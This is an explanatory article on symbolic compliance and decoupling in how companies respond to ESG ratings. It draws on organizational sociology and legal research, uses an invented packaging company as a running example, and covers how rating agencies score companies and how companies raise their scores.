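# Symbolic Compliance and Decoupling in Corporate Responses to Ratings

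## What is symbolic compliance with a rating?

Symbolic compliance is a term from organizational sociology for meeting an outside demand with visible policies, offices or statements that change little in daily work. A rating creates such a demand when an outside body publishes a company's score or grade on a set of criteria and the company wants a better one. Suppose a rating agency gives Tarn Packaging, an invented company with 4,000 employees at six plants, a zero on the criterion "has a whistleblower policy" (a whistleblower is an employee who reports wrongdoing). Tarn's managers could spend a weekend writing a two-page document that promises staff won't be punished for reporting, and post it on the company website. They could instead build a reporting channel that staff use, which might take a year and a fair amount of money. Someone outside the chain of command would have to take the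 calls, someone would have to investigate them, and a machine operator on the night shift would have to believe she won't be fired for calling. Both responses would earn the same points, because the criterion covers only whether a policy exists.

The criterion is partly invented, but "Whistleblower Programmes" is on the list of criteria used by Sustainalytics, a large rating agency. Cornaggia and Cornaggia (2024) studied ten years of the agency's data in *ESG Ratings Management*. Sustainalytics sells ESG ratings, which score a company's environmental, social and governance record, mainly for investors. Non-profits and university groups publish ratings for the general public, called scorecards, and some of these cover AI developers.

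### How a rater builds a score

The arithmetic is simple. In the period that Cornaggia and Cornaggia cover, August 2009 to September 2019, a Sustainalytics rating was a weighted sum. The company had a raw score *s* between 0 and 100 on each criterion, each criterion had a weight *w*, and the rating was

R = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

with the weights adding up to 100%. The agency used 163 criteria in all, but only about 63 of them for an average company in an average month. A raw score could in principle take any value from 0 to 100. In practice the researchers found only 17 different values, and the commonest were 100 and 0, because many of the criteria are in effect yes-or-no questions.

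They also print the figures for one anonymized company. In October 2011, whistleblower programmes carried 2% of its total weight. If Tarn had the same weights, going from zero to full marks on that criterion would add 2 points to a rating out of 100. Carbon intensity, which is greenhouse gas emissions relative to the size of the business, carried 0.5%, so going from the worst score to the best would add half a point. This comparison slightly overstates the cynic's case. The heaviest item, at 6.5%, was controversies and incidents in the company's operations, which Tarn can't remove by writing a policy. The real whistleblower criterion also allows partial credit, since the anonymized company scored 50 out of 100 on it.

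Sustainalytics changed its method in October 2019. Its current rating estimates how much risk a company has left unmanaged, so a lower number is better. The part that scores management is still a weighted sum. According to Sustainalytics' *Information Center for Issuers* (2025), analysts score 70 to 90 criteria for most large and medium-sized companies and 20 to 30 for most small ones. They look at policy commitments, programmes to carry them out, figures on whether those programmes met their targets, and how the company handles controversies. The London Stock Exchange Group (LSEG) describes its scores as an assessment of the "policies, systems and processes" by which a company manages ESG risks, and uses 220 key indicators.

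According to Pfaff and Utermarck (2026), in *The evolving landscape of ESG ratings and data products*, raters use public sources and questionnaires, and estimate figures from proxies or sector data when neither provides them. *Rate the Raters 2025* (2025), a survey report by the sustainability consultancy ERM, distinguishes "active" raters, which require data from the company, from "passive" ones, which collect public information and invite the company to review it.

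Sustainalytics is closer to the passive kind. Its *ESG Risk Ratings Issuer Backgrounder* lists what an analyst reviews: annual and sustainability reports, regulatory filings, news, the websites and reports of non-governmental organizations, a few shared databases, and feedback from the company. The list does not include plant visits. Companies give feedback through an online portal, where they download a "Fact Check Report" and submit comments with supporting documents. Sustainalytics asks them not to comment on criteria where they already have the maximum score. This presumably saves the analysts time, but it also means most of the comments they receive will be arguments for a higher score.

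Pfaff and Utermarck point out that most ESG ratings assess risks to the company's own finances, so a very good rating need not mean the company has a good effect on the environment or society. In early 2026, MSCI gave Goldman Sachs AA, the second-best of its seven grades. ISS, whose method also considers effects on society and the environment, gave the bank a C- on a scale from A+ to D-. The two agencies differ in many other ways, so ISS's wider scope explains at most part of the gap.

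### What a company can fix in a week

Sustainalytics intends each of its criteria to measure preparedness, disclosure or performance, and Cornaggia and Cornaggia sorted all 163 into these classes.

A company meets a preparedness criterion, such as "Human Rights Policy" or "Policy on Money Laundering", by having a policy, programme or office. Tarn's lawyer could write both of these policies within a week, probably by adapting someone else's.

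A company meets a disclosure criterion by publishing information, for example by reporting its emissions through the Carbon Disclosure Project, a non-profit scheme. How quickly Tarn can do this depends on what information it already has. If the energy bills for all six plants are in one spreadsheet, a week may be enough. If the criterion requires a report on how Tarn monitors its suppliers, and Tarn doesn't monitor them, it first has to build a system for collecting the data.

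A performance criterion requires a measured result, such as lower carbon intensity or lower staff turnover. Tarn cannot change last year's turnover, and if it raises wages or replaces a bad plant manager now, it will take a year or so to find out whether fewer people left.

A rating should be easy to raise on paper to the extent that it consists of preparedness criteria. In the sample of Cornaggia and Cornaggia, these make up only 32% of the observations, while disclosure criteria make up 8% and performance criteria 60%. But the performance class is broad enough to include having a corporate foundation and having signed the UN Global Compact, a voluntary pledge on human rights, labour, the environment and corruption that a chief executive can sign quickly. *Do Firms Care About ESG Ratings* (2024) defines performance more strictly, as the actual impact of a firm's practices, and disclosure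 as the quantity and quality of the information it provides. By that standard 60% is too high, though it is hard to say by how much without going through the criteria one at a time.

Preparedness criteria are still informative when a company scores zero, because a company with no whistleblower policy probably has no working whistleblower channel either. But a company can earn full marks for having a policy even if the channel doesn't work.

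### Two kinds of gap

If Tarn posts its document and does nothing more, it has complied symbolically, leaving a gap between what it has written and what its people do. Sociologists call such a gap decoupling, an idea that goes back to a 1977 article by John Meyer and Brian Rowan. In *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012), Bromley and Powell argued that the word had come to cover only one of two gaps, and that the neglected one was more common and more consequential.

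In policy-practice decoupling, the familiar kind, a company adopts a policy that its people don't follow. *Faking It or Muddling Through* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) gives the example of British American Tobacco, which had formal health and safety policies while labourers in Brazil and Kenya worked without protective clothing. The paper cites a 2004 report by the charity Christian Aid.

In means-ends decoupling, people carry out the policy, but it doesn't achieve its intended result. Athanasopoulou, Marti and colleagues (2024), in *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling*, cite Nestlé, which put substantial effort into a system for monitoring and remedying child labour in its supply chain, including local training. Many years later, the system had not substantially reduced child labour on cocoa farms. It would be odd to call this symbolic compliance, since much of the daily work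 did change.

Tarn could end up in either position. If it only posts the document on its website, it has decoupled policy from practice. If it hires a hotline firm, trains every shift and answers each call within two days, but the purchasing manager at one plant keeps taking kickbacks because the people who know about it are afraid of him, its practice matches its policy but does not achieve its purpose. Under the yes-or-no criterion, Tarn gets full marks in both cases, the same as it would for a hotline that worked.

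More inspection helps much more with the first gap than with the second, a view Athanasopoulou and colleagues attribute to Bromley and Powell. The hotline shows why this is plausible. An inspector can call the number and see whether anyone answers. But if the hotline receives three calls a year, the inspector can't easily tell whether there is little wrongdoing at Tarn or employees are afraid to report it, because nobody has a count of unreported wrongdoing.

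Even the first gap takes a lot of work to establish from outside. Crilly and colleagues conducted 359 interviews, about 21 per company, and read internal strategy documents to work out how 17 companies carried out their social responsibility policies. That work would be hard to repeat for the more than 16,000 companies that Sustainalytics rates.

### Lies, delays and greenwashing

Decoupling doesn't require a false statement, but lying does. Tarn's policy might read "employees may report concerns to the compliance officer", which is true even if no employee has ever heard of the compliance officer. If Tarn has no hotline but tells the rating agency that forty people used one last year, it has lied, and if it did so to win a contract, it may have committed fraud. The distinction is not always this clear, because many sentences in policies can be read as either promises or descriptions. "We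 investigate every report" is a rule when a lawyer drafts it, but it is false if it is still on the company's web page after a report has come in and nobody has investigated.

Slow implementation is harder to tell apart from symbolic compliance. Every policy starts with a gap between what it says and what the company does, and with slow implementation that gap is closing. Haack and colleagues, in *Talking the Talk, Moral Entrapment, Creeping Commitment*, observe that corporate responsibility standards typically enter an organization's routines well after the organization has endorsed them. A week after posting its document, Tarn looks the same whether or not it means to build the channel. An observer has to check at least twice, some time apart, or find evidence of steps that only a company serious about the policy would bother to take, such as a budget line, a named person or a training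 date. A rating that records only whether the policy exists gives full marks in the first week and doesn't measure any later progress.

Greenwashing is misleading publicity about a company's environmental record, and it can occur with or without decoupling. Tarn would be decoupling without greenwashing if it ignored its own environmental policy for years but never advertised it. It could also greenwash without decoupling by printing green leaves on its plastic trays when it had no environmental policy to ignore. Cornaggia and Cornaggia cite work by Duchin, Gao and Xu, who found that companies can also greenwash by selling their polluting plants, which has no effect on the level of pollution. The seller's own emissions fall, and the figure it publishes may be accurate, but the plant keeps running under another owner. So a company can improve even on a performance criterion without reducing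 total pollution, at least if the rater counts only the company's own emissions.

Decoupling is a gap between policy and practice, and it does not by itself imply bad faith. This was the main point of Crilly and colleagues, who compared multinationals of similar size in the same industry, some of which carried out their social responsibility policies while others did so unevenly. In some of the companies that did so unevenly, managers were "faking it", taking advantage of knowing more about their own practices than outsiders could find out. In others they were "muddling through". Outsiders wanted incompatible things, managers disagreed about what to do, and each unit worked out its own answer. An executive at a chemicals company told the researchers that "we can't manage everything from the center". At Tarn, head office might post the whistleblower policy in good faith and leave the details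 to the plants, and two might then set up a phone line, one put a letterbox in the canteen and three forget about the policy.

Such accounts mention muddle so often that one might be suspicious. The researchers reached each company through the executives in charge of social responsibility, and an executive who had been faking compliance would have good reason to describe the result as a muddle. The researchers also held 190 interviews with outsiders, such as activists, regulators and unions, alongside 169 with managers. But the outsiders could say more about what a company did than about what its managers had intended.

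## Why do organizations adopt policies they do not carry out?

The oldest theory of decoupling relies little on managers' intentions. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) asked why organizations have formal structure, meaning a plan for their activities that sets out offices and departments and the goals and policies that link them. Most theorists of the time followed Max Weber in assuming that organizations have formal structure because complicated work needs coordinating. But researchers who had observed organizations from the inside kept finding that people broke rules and that nobody implemented some decisions. If formal structure coordinates so little of the work, coordination can't be the only reason to have it.

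### Signs of a proper organization

Meyer and Rowan argued that organizations adopt many structures because society sees them as signs of a properly run organization. They called the beliefs behind this "myths", meaning that people accept them without checking their effects, though they may be true. Psychologists develop a theory of how to select staff, universities certify people in it, and eventually a large company without a personnel department looks careless, whether or not personnel departments pick better workers. By then the parts of such a department already exist, and a manager can assemble them with little effort. Tarn's lawyer does the same kind of thing when adapting another company's whistleblower policy over a weekend.

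An organization with the parts people expect gains legitimacy, meaning that outsiders and its own staff accept it as proper and mostly stop asking questions. It can then get loans, donations and investments more easily. Lacking an expected part can be expensive. Meyer and Rowan give the example of a large employer with no medical facilities for its workers, which insurers and courts come to see as negligent. Their other examples include a No Smoking sign, which protects a building's owner against a charge of negligence even if nobody enforces it, and econometric forecasts, which reassure investors even when no one reads, understands or believes them. If the plan fails, managers can cite the forecast as evidence that they were prudent. Tarn could similarly cite its policy if the police ever arrested the purchasing manager who takes kickbacks.

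A rating makes this pressure more definite. In 1977 a manager had to learn from lawyers, competitors and business schools what a proper company should have, whereas a rating agency lists the items and gives each a weight.

The boldest of the article's six propositions is that organizations with the expected structures get more resources and survive longer, whether or not those structures make them more efficient. Meyer and Rowan did not test this, as the article is theoretical and has no original data. They end by suggesting studies, such as an experiment on whether banks lend more to a firm that attaches econometric projections to its plans.

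### Keeping the policy away from the work

Meyer and Rowan argued that a structure often gets in the way of an organization's work, which gives the organization a reason beyond expense not to carry it out. A university that hires a Nobel Prize winner gains prestige, and perhaps grants and brighter students, but gets less teaching for each dollar it spends. General rules also fit particular cases badly, as when a government imposes a curriculum that doesn't suit the pupils being taught. Tarn's standard policy might require staff to report wrongdoing to human resources, even at a plant where the person in that role is the plant manager's sister-in-law. Rules also come from different places and contradict each other.

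The organization could refuse the outside demand, but it would lose the support that comes with meeting it. It could cut itself off from outsiders or admit that its official structure doesn't suit its work, but either would hurt its reputation. It could also promise reform, though this would concede that its present arrangements are inadequate. Meyer and Rowan thought the stable solution was decoupling, in which the organization keeps both its official structure and its way of working but lets the two diverge.

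In their account, managers hand work to professionals and don't watch them do it. Goals become vague, and figures on results disappear or go uncollected. Hospitals, they wrote, "treat, not cure, patients" and try to ignore information on cure rates. People coordinate informally, so a talent for getting along with colleagues matters more than one would expect from the organization chart. As a result, organizations in the same industry look alike on paper while their practices vary a good deal. If that is right, companies with identical marks on preparedness criteria may have little else in common.

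Decoupling depends on good faith. Staff assume that their colleagues are doing their jobs, and they tactfully overlook signs to the contrary. Outsiders such as accrediting agencies, boards of trustees and government bodies likewise accept credentials and vague goals at face value. An inspection would break the assumption of good faith and might uncover something embarrassing, so both sides have reasons to avoid inspections or turn them into a formality. Sustainalytics' list of sources includes no plant visits, which is probably what Meyer and Rowan would have expected.

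They insisted that the confidence this produces is "in no way fraudulent". People who feel trusted often work hard behind the scenes to make things work. They took no position on whether the arrangement leaves society worse off. That neutrality seems fair when a teacher quietly drops an unsuitable lesson, but it is harder to accept when nobody answers a whistleblower line.

The theory also fits some activities better than others. Meyer and Rowan worked at a Stanford research centre on teaching, and many of their examples are schools, hospitals and public agencies, where outsiders find it hard to judge the product. They contrasted these with car makers, because customers can inspect each car and a court can find it defective, but no court can as easily discredit a high school graduate. Most companies have activities of both kinds. Tarn has to run its production lines roughly as its manuals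 require because customers will return a tray that leaks, but they have no similar check on whether it follows its whistleblower policy.

### When courts accept the policy as proof

Employment law let researchers follow such structures over decades. The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbade employers to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, but did not clearly define discrimination. Lauren Edelman, a sociologist and law professor at Berkeley, studied how employers responded. According to *Organizations and Law* (2024), a Talking About Organizations podcast episode on her work, her 1992 article on the Act identifies three features of a law that leave organizations to work out compliance for themselves: ambiguous terms, constraints on procedures, and weak enforcement. Employers created equal-opportunity offices, antidiscrimination policies and internal grievance procedures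 that let employees complain without going to court. When one employer's solution withstood a legal challenge, others were likely to copy it.

*Equal Opportunity Law and the Construction of Internal Labor Markets*, by Dobbin, Sutton and colleagues, found that equal-opportunity law drove the spread of formal promotion systems after 1964, although no statute explicitly required any particular system. The researchers traced when 279 organizations adopted such systems and concluded that managers were experimenting with practices they hoped judges would approve. John Meyer was one of the researchers, so this support does not come from a rival school, but the data are separate from Edelman's.

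Edelman then argued that companies also influence the law. They respond to a vague law by designing their own compliance structures. Personnel managers and lawyers recommend these structures to one another until they seem normal. Employers' lawyers then present them to judges as evidence of fair treatment, and judges begin to accept them as such. She called this legal endogeneity, because the meaning of the law comes partly from inside the organizations it regulates.

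In *When Organizations Rule*, Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011) tested the last step on a random sample of 1,024 federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999. For each opinion, they recorded whether the judge mentioned an organizational structure, such as a grievance procedure, treated it as relevant to the question of discrimination, and deferred to it. They counted a judge as deferring if the judge inferred from the structure that the employer had not discriminated, without explicitly examining whether the structure was adequate or worked. Deference increased over the period. It was most likely when the plaintiff had little clout and when the judge had to rule on something unobservable, such as an employer's intent.

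This last pattern is informative because judges most need a shortcut in those cases. A judge can't observe a supervisor's intent, but can see that the company has a procedure for multi-person promotion decisions. The researchers also found more deference in cases about intent than in harassment cases. The Supreme Court expressly made grievance procedures relevant to harassment in 1998, but the sample ends in 1999, so most of the harassment opinions came before those decisions, which weakens the comparison.

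In *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose*, Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015) used the same data and found that employers were much more likely to win when the judge deferred. The effect was especially strong in opinions by liberal judges, who otherwise tended to favour plaintiffs more than conservative judges did. One would expect the reverse if deference simply meant siding with business. The researchers suggest that a familiar procedure makes judges think of a fair and rational employer, and that busy judges don't always correct that impression.

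The deference may also be a result of the decision rather than a cause of it, since a judge who has already concluded that the employer is innocent may mention its grievance procedure as one more reason. A statistical analysis of written opinions can't entirely rule this out. Some of the procedures may also have been good, in which case the judge reached the right answer without checking whether the procedure worked.

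So it matters whether the structures worked. In *Working Law*, Edelman (2016) pointed out that virtually all American companies have antidiscrimination policies, yet women and minorities remain scarce at the top and tend to earn less. She granted that the policies represent some progress. The remaining inequality has other causes too, so by itself it doesn't show that the policies are hollow. A 2006 study by Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, cited by Krieger and colleagues, provides better evidence. It found that diversity training, diversity evaluations and networking programmes for minorities did little to improve the position of women and minorities. Agreements with the government that held companies accountable for goals and timetables brought more of them into management. A judge who gave equal credit to every structure would have missed this difference.

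A rater who gives a company full marks just for having a policy is in much the same position as that judge. The later steps of Edelman's argument could also apply. If raters base their criteria on what well-regarded companies already have, those companies will have helped set the criteria used to rate them.

Ari Waldman, a law professor, has extended the argument to technology companies. *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020) draws on interviews with engineers, privacy professionals and executives of firms that sell compliance products, along with product demonstrations, webinars and industry literature. Waldman concluded that "toothless trainings, audits, and paper trails" were standing in for the protection of people's data. *Privacy, Practice, and Performance* (2022) went further. Waldman argued that people who repeatedly fill in documents such as privacy impact assessments, in which a company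 sets out the risks that a product poses to personal data, come to think that filling them in is what privacy law consists of. On this account, the staff have lost sight of the difference between the form and the protection, and aren't hiding anything.

Other researchers who studied privacy officers were more hopeful. Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan found in *Privacy on the Ground* that empowered chief privacy officers were pushing their companies to build privacy into new products. Waldman (2018) acknowledges this finding in *Designing Without Privacy*. Both accounts may be accurate, since a privacy officer can have real influence at one company and only a title at another.

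### Who gains from an unused plan

In Meyer and Rowan's account, decoupling benefits the organization as a whole, and it is hard to identify anyone who decided on it. In *Substance and Symbolism in CEOs' Long-Term Incentive Plans* (1994), James Westphal and Edward Zajac examined a case in which particular people stood to gain. They studied 570 of the largest US corporations over two decades. A long-term incentive plan ties part of an executive's pay to the company's performance over several years, to give the executive a reason to want what shareholders want. A substantial number of the companies adopted such plans and then made little or no use of them.

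Companies were more likely to announce a performance-pay plan without carrying it out when the chief executive was powerful and when the company had been performing poorly. Both findings make sense if chief executives would rather not have their pay depend on performance. A weak board that wants to look firm can announce a plan, and a strong chief executive can keep it from being carried out. A company that is performing poorly has more need to reassure its shareholders, and its chief executive has more to lose from performance-based pay.

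Timing mattered too. Companies that adopted the plans early were more likely to use them to align the chief executive's interests with the shareholders', while later adopters seem to have wanted the legitimacy. This fits Meyer and Rowan quite well. Before a practice is expected, a company has little reason to adopt it other than wanting the practice itself. Once every respectable company has it, adoption is much weaker evidence about the company. The same could happen to a rating criterion, which would distinguish good companies from bad ones at first, but gradually less so as the rest adopted the policy.

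Westphal and Zajac (1998), in *Symbolic Management of Stockholders*, examined more than 400 corporations over ten years and found that share prices could rise significantly on purely symbolic action, such as adopting an incentive plan that the company never put into effect. Investors have money at stake and reason to be sceptical, but they can't know on the day of the announcement whether the company will use the plan. If some companies do, investors can reasonably bid up the shares of all of them a little.

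In the same study, symbolic adoption also deterred other, more substantive reforms that would have reduced the chief executive's control over the board. Unused plans therefore did some damage, apparently by satisfying shareholders who might otherwise have demanded something better.

The pair later found the same behaviour in share buybacks, in which a company buys its own shares from investors. Companies were more likely to announce buybacks and not carry them out when top executives had power over the board, or when the company had ties to others that had already done this. The latter finding suggests that executives learn from one another that they can get away with it.

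The researchers could check pay plans and buybacks against records of whether companies granted the awards and bought the shares. Few items on an ESG rating leave such clear evidence, and companies are unlikely to behave better where nobody can check. Still, these studies cover large American companies in the late twentieth century, and chief executives had an unusually direct interest in pay and buybacks. They probably care much less about whether their company has a human rights policy.

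### What happens when outsiders start checking

Meyer and Rowan assumed that outsiders would mostly take organizations on trust. Ramoglou, Jayasekera and Soobaroyen (2024), in *Do Policymakers Mean What They Say?*, describe a common view among later researchers that this trust has declined since the 1970s and that auditing has grown to replace it, particularly in Britain and North America. In *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, Bromley and Powell argue that when outsiders demand accountability and transparency, organizations have to bring their practice into line with their policies. This closes the gap between policy and practice, but if nobody knows whether the policy leads to the goal, it opens a second kind of decoupling, between means and ends.

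*From Policy-Practice to Means-Ends Decoupling in Organizations*, a literature review by Jabbouri, Schneckenberg and Truong (2022), describes a sequence that begins when an organization adopts a policy for show. As monitoring increases, the organization feels compelled to put effort into a policy it never meant to carry out. It then carries out the policy but still doesn't achieve the goal. In one of the review's examples, the partners in a research consortium committed substantial resources to a joint project that failed anyway. In another, the British police service adopted part-time working but ended up with only slightly more part-time posts.

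Ramoglou and colleagues give a fuller case from their long study of a development charity in South East Asia, which they call TDO. Donors wanted evidence that the charity was managing aid rationally, so its head office in Britain introduced "beneficiary statistics", a count of the people each project helped. The Asian office took the count seriously. It had been good at designing small pilot projects for local conditions, but it began to repeat existing projects because each repeat added a few thousand beneficiaries. It avoided advocacy, whose beneficiaries are hard to count. Work meant to improve health became "counting toilets". The number of toilets rose, but there was hardly any evidence that anyone was healthier. The director for Asian operations said that it was a success "in the books" but a failure to the people who worked there.

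Decoupling can protect good work from a bad measure. No one at TDO was faking compliance. Meyer and Rowan would have expected its Asian office to send head office some plausible numbers and carry on as before. If it had done so, the people it served might have been better off.

Bromley and Powell expected three further consequences. Organizations become more complex internally because someone has to collect and check the figures. They divert resources from their main goals. They also reform endlessly, presumably because each reform disappoints and leads to another. Meyer and Rowan had thought that an organization couldn't survive by promising reform, since the promise discredits its current arrangements, but if Bromley and Powell are right, many organizations now do.

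It is uncertain how far the shift has gone. Bromley and Powell reviewed existing research and did not count gaps of either kind, so their claim that the means-ends gap is now the more common one is a judgement, and it applies to settings where monitoring is strong. The older kind of gap would probably survive under a rating that checks only for documents. Tougher checking can also have a drawback. Frank Wijen, another organization theorist, has argued that rules strict enough to secure compliance can make the goal harder to reach.

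### Rankings that get inside

The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder disagreed more directly with the idea that organizations can keep outside evaluations from changing how they work. They studied the annual ranking of American law schools by the magazine *U.S. News & World Report*. *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007) described how schools changed because they were being measured, which is what "reactivity" means. Schools moved scholarship money towards applicants with high admission test scores because the ranking counted those scores. Some placed students with lower scores in part-time programmes that the ranking left out, or gave their own graduates temporary jobs to raise their reported employment rate.

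Many people in law schools thought the ranking was a poor measure of legal education. In *The Discipline of Rankings* (2009), Sauder and Espeland explained why they still couldn't do the minimum and get on with teaching. A fall of a few places could mean fewer applicants, so deans and admissions staff worried about the ranking all year. Those who tried to manipulate it had to study it closely, and even those who resisted it had to keep it in mind. Over time, many came to judge their own schools by it. Fewer and fewer people inside the schools still saw the ranking as an outside standard, which made decoupling harder because it depends on such people.

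This contradicts Meyer and Rowan less than it appears to. Hiring your own graduates for a few months to improve an employment figure is clearly cosmetic, but Espeland and Sauder deny that the rest of the school stays the same. A school that spends its scholarship money on applicants with high test scores has changed its practice but may not produce better lawyers, so many of Espeland and Sauder's examples would also support Bromley and Powell's argument.

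How an organization responds to a rating probably depends on what the rating counts and who acts on it. The law school ranking was built largely from figures, and a dean who wanted a better figure had to admit different students or spend money differently. Applicants used this one dominant ranking to choose between schools, and because it put schools in order, a school could fall merely because others rose. Under these conditions it is very difficult for a school to leave its response to one office. If a rating mainly counts policies and programmes, and its readers rarely act on small differences, a company can leave its whole response to a sustainability department. Competition between ratings should also weaken the pressure. Goldman Sachs can quote its AA from MSCI and omit its C- from ISS, whereas a law school with one important ranking had no other rating to quote.

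Most ESG ratings contain criteria of both types, so both responses may occur in one company. A performance criterion on staff turnover could concern every plant manager at Tarn, particularly if head office tied their bonuses to it, whereas the whistleblower criterion would occupy the lawyer for a weekend.

### Practice without a policy, and ceremony by agreement

All of these accounts assume that organizations do no more than they promise in their written policies, but some do more. Desai (2026), in *Decoupling in a Different Way*, studied community policing in a nationwide panel of US law enforcement agencies. The public can see whether officers do this work, so an agency gains little by pretending. A formal policy would also raise expectations and make the practice harder to change or drop later. Desai predicted that agencies that used the practice more would be more likely to have a formal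 policy, but that this link would be weaker where outsiders made competing demands. The data supported both predictions, but not a third idea, that powerful outsiders could more readily push agencies into writing policies as the practices became commonplace.

Police agencies answer to voters and mayors, and companies may have different reasons for keeping quiet. But a company that fears lawsuits could easily reason the same way and decide that a good practice is safer if nobody has promised it in writing. Suppose the machine operators at one of Tarn's plants have for years taken their complaints to a trusted retired foreman, who gets things fixed. A rater who reads only policies would give the plant a zero on a preparedness criterion, which would be as misleading as full marks for an empty document. The possibility of such cases weakens the presumption that a company with no policy has no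 practice either.

Ramoglou and colleagues argue that policymakers often don't want organizations to carry out the practices they promote, although researchers usually assume they do. Policymakers promote a practice because their position obliges them to, and silently expect organizations to understand that adopting it ceremonially is enough. The researchers call this "the institutional game". It works only among people who share enough background to recognize what is not meant literally. When a demand reaches people without that background, they may carry it out in earnest, and the ritual then develops independently of what the policymakers intended.

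The argument is plausible but hard to test, because unspoken expectations leave no record and a policymaker whose scheme has failed has every reason to say afterwards that no one was meant to take it seriously. Ramoglou and colleagues propose that policymakers be open about what they expect. This might spare an office like TDO's much of the work of counting toilets, but it would be awkward if donors heard, since the ceremony is meant to reassure them.

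They also limit the claim to auditing and accounting practices that quantify organizational life, and exclude practices that express ethical commitments, such as respect for people or the environment. ESG ratings belong to both groups because they quantify ethical commitments. An investor who buys the rating may want only a figure to show clients, and Tarn's weekend document would satisfy that investor. It would not satisfy the activist who campaigned for the whistleblower criterion and wanted a phone line that someone answers.

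## How do companies raise their scores, and what do rating consultants do?

At a large company, dealing with raters is a regular part of somebody's job. Slager and Gond (2022), in *The politics of reactivity*, studied 60 multinationals and found that the job usually belonged to the corporate social responsibility (CSR) department, though at about a quarter, investor relations handled or shared it. At 34 of the 60, someone reported the company's scores to top executives.

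*The influence of proxy advisors and ESG rating agencies* (2023) examines how raters affect the FTSE 350, roughly the 350 largest companies on the London Stock Exchange. The Financial Reporting Council, a British regulator, commissioned the study from the consultancy Morrow Sodali and Durham University Business School, which surveyed 48 companies and interviewed 13 in depth. All the interviewees said that fear of a bad rating was not a significant consideration when their company set its strategy. Most had still concluded that they had to "play the game" by giving raters the information they looked for. Both answers can be true if companies leave ratings mainly to the people who write their reports. But few executives would admit to letting a rating agency set their strategy, so their answer about strategy deserves some caution.

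### Finding the missing points

A company first has to decide which raters are worth its time. One manager in the British study had worked out which agencies the company's investors used and how much investment each one influenced. In ERM's 2025 survey, 45% of companies dealt actively with three to five raters. The share dealing with more than ten fell from 19% in 2023 to 8% in 2025, though some of the fall may be because the later survey reached a more international group of companies.

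Someone then goes through the last score to see where the company lost points. A sustainability manager at an energy company told ERM that "gap analyses become the layout for what disclosures are missing", and that the company then decides what it can achieve in the next year. The list of missing disclosures will include some things the company already does but has never mentioned, which it can disclose by adding a paragraph to its next annual report. It will also include things the company doesn't do at all, which may require a new department.

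Raising a score is partly guesswork because raters don't fully explain their scores. One company secretary complained that an agency had changed quite a few of the company's scores without giving a reason. A North American company told ERM that the same answers had earned different marks from one year to the next.

### Using the rater's words

Sometimes a company can raise its score with a single sentence. One company in the British study had never mentioned toxic waste in its reports, because it had none, and a rater marked it down. When the company wrote that it had no toxic waste, its score went up. An insurer had published no data on product toxicity because its products were insurance policies. It was getting poor marks in that category, and its company secretary suspected that the missing data was the reason.

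Both companies had a fair claim to the extra points. A score that rises only because of new wording can therefore be more accurate than the old one, so it is risky to treat every improvement on paper as symbolic compliance.

But the same technique also works when the company has nothing to report. Many interviewees said they had to use particular terms to be sure raters would pick up the information. One thought a company could write at length about being a responsible business and get no credit if it never mentioned ESG. A manager in Slager and Gond's study recalled that a rater had been about to dock points because the company hadn't used a specific word, which the manager no longer remembered.

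The agencies disputed some of this. Only three of those the British team approached agreed to take part. Their representatives accepted that the agencies made errors, but said they made fewer than companies believed. They also said that analysts checked any data collected by software.

Suppose Tarn's lawyer learns that a rater searches for the heading "Grievance mechanism". The lawyer could accurately describe under it the retired foreman who has handled complaints at one plant for years, and the company would get credit for something real. The lawyer could instead put the weekend whistleblower document there. The two paragraphs would look much the same to a rater who has never visited the plant.

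### Questionnaires and disputed drafts

Raters that ask companies for data create more work for them. One multinational told Slager and Gond that it was about to spend two full months on the questionnaire from RobecoSAM, whose rating business now belongs to S&P Global. Another kept its employment data in 55 systems in different countries. When raters asked what proportion of its workforce did a particular thing, it answered for its home country only. This saved a lot of effort and may also have made the company look better, since multinationals seldom have their worst working conditions in their home country.

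Many raters then let the company comment on the assessment. In the survey for the Financial Reporting Council, 83% of companies said that at least one ESG rating agency had invited comments in the previous two years, and 33% had approached an agency themselves. Among those that commented, 17% said the assessment reflected their comments in all cases and 66% said it did in some cases. Of the companies whose comments were reflected in at least some cases, 6% said the rating changed every time, 54% said it changed some of the time, and about a third didn't know. That means about half of the companies that commented (83% × 60%) got at least one rating changed.

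The survey had only 48 respondents, so those percentages reflect a few dozen companies at most. They also don't distinguish between agencies correcting real mistakes and agencies giving in to persistent companies. Companies were gloomier in the interviews, and several described agencies that had declined to engage. Companies also objected to raters bringing up old news. One company had a case from ten years earlier that had been slow to close. A rater's headline made it look new, and shareholders contacted the company to say they had heard it had the problem again.

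A manager at a defence company told Slager and Gond that the company had threatened raters with legal action a few times over what it considered misrepresentation, and that this "tends to scare them into actually taking out the offending statements". The statements may well have been wrong, but a small rating agency might also delete an accurate statement to avoid a lawsuit.

### When managers think it pays

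Clementino and Perkins interviewed companies operating in Italy about what they did after being rated (*How do companies respond to environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings?*, 2020). Most of the companies were utilities, according to *After Juukan Gorge can anyone ever believe an ESG rating again*, an article about the research in The Fifth Estate, an Australian news site. The most common response was to publish more information on the points that raters assessed, in a format that suited the raters. Fewer companies changed their policies, practices or performance.

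The researchers sorted the responses into four types, by whether companies conformed or resisted along two dimensions of their behaviour. Active conformers were the only companies that wrote new policies in response to a rating and acted on them. Passive conformers grudgingly met some of the requirements, or looked for a compromise between what they wanted to do and what they wanted to be seen doing. Other companies were dismissive or hostile, or tried to influence the rating process.

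The finding that only active conformers changed their policies may be partly true by definition, if companies were classed as active because they changed their policies. The more useful result is that a company's response depended on whether its managers believed a better rating would bring material benefits, and on whether the raters' demands fitted its strategy. The managers had in mind reputational and strategic benefits as well as financial ones.

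A manager's view of whether investors use ratings could plausibly decide how the company responds, because changing a practice costs money every year, while adding a page to a report costs little. A manager who thinks investors choose shares by their ratings can justify the change to the board, but one who thinks nobody reads ratings will struggle to justify even the extra page. Clementino and Perkins conclude that ratings don't simply make organizations alike. Italian utilities had more freedom in how they responded than the American law schools that Espeland and Sauder studied, which could not safely ignore their ranking.

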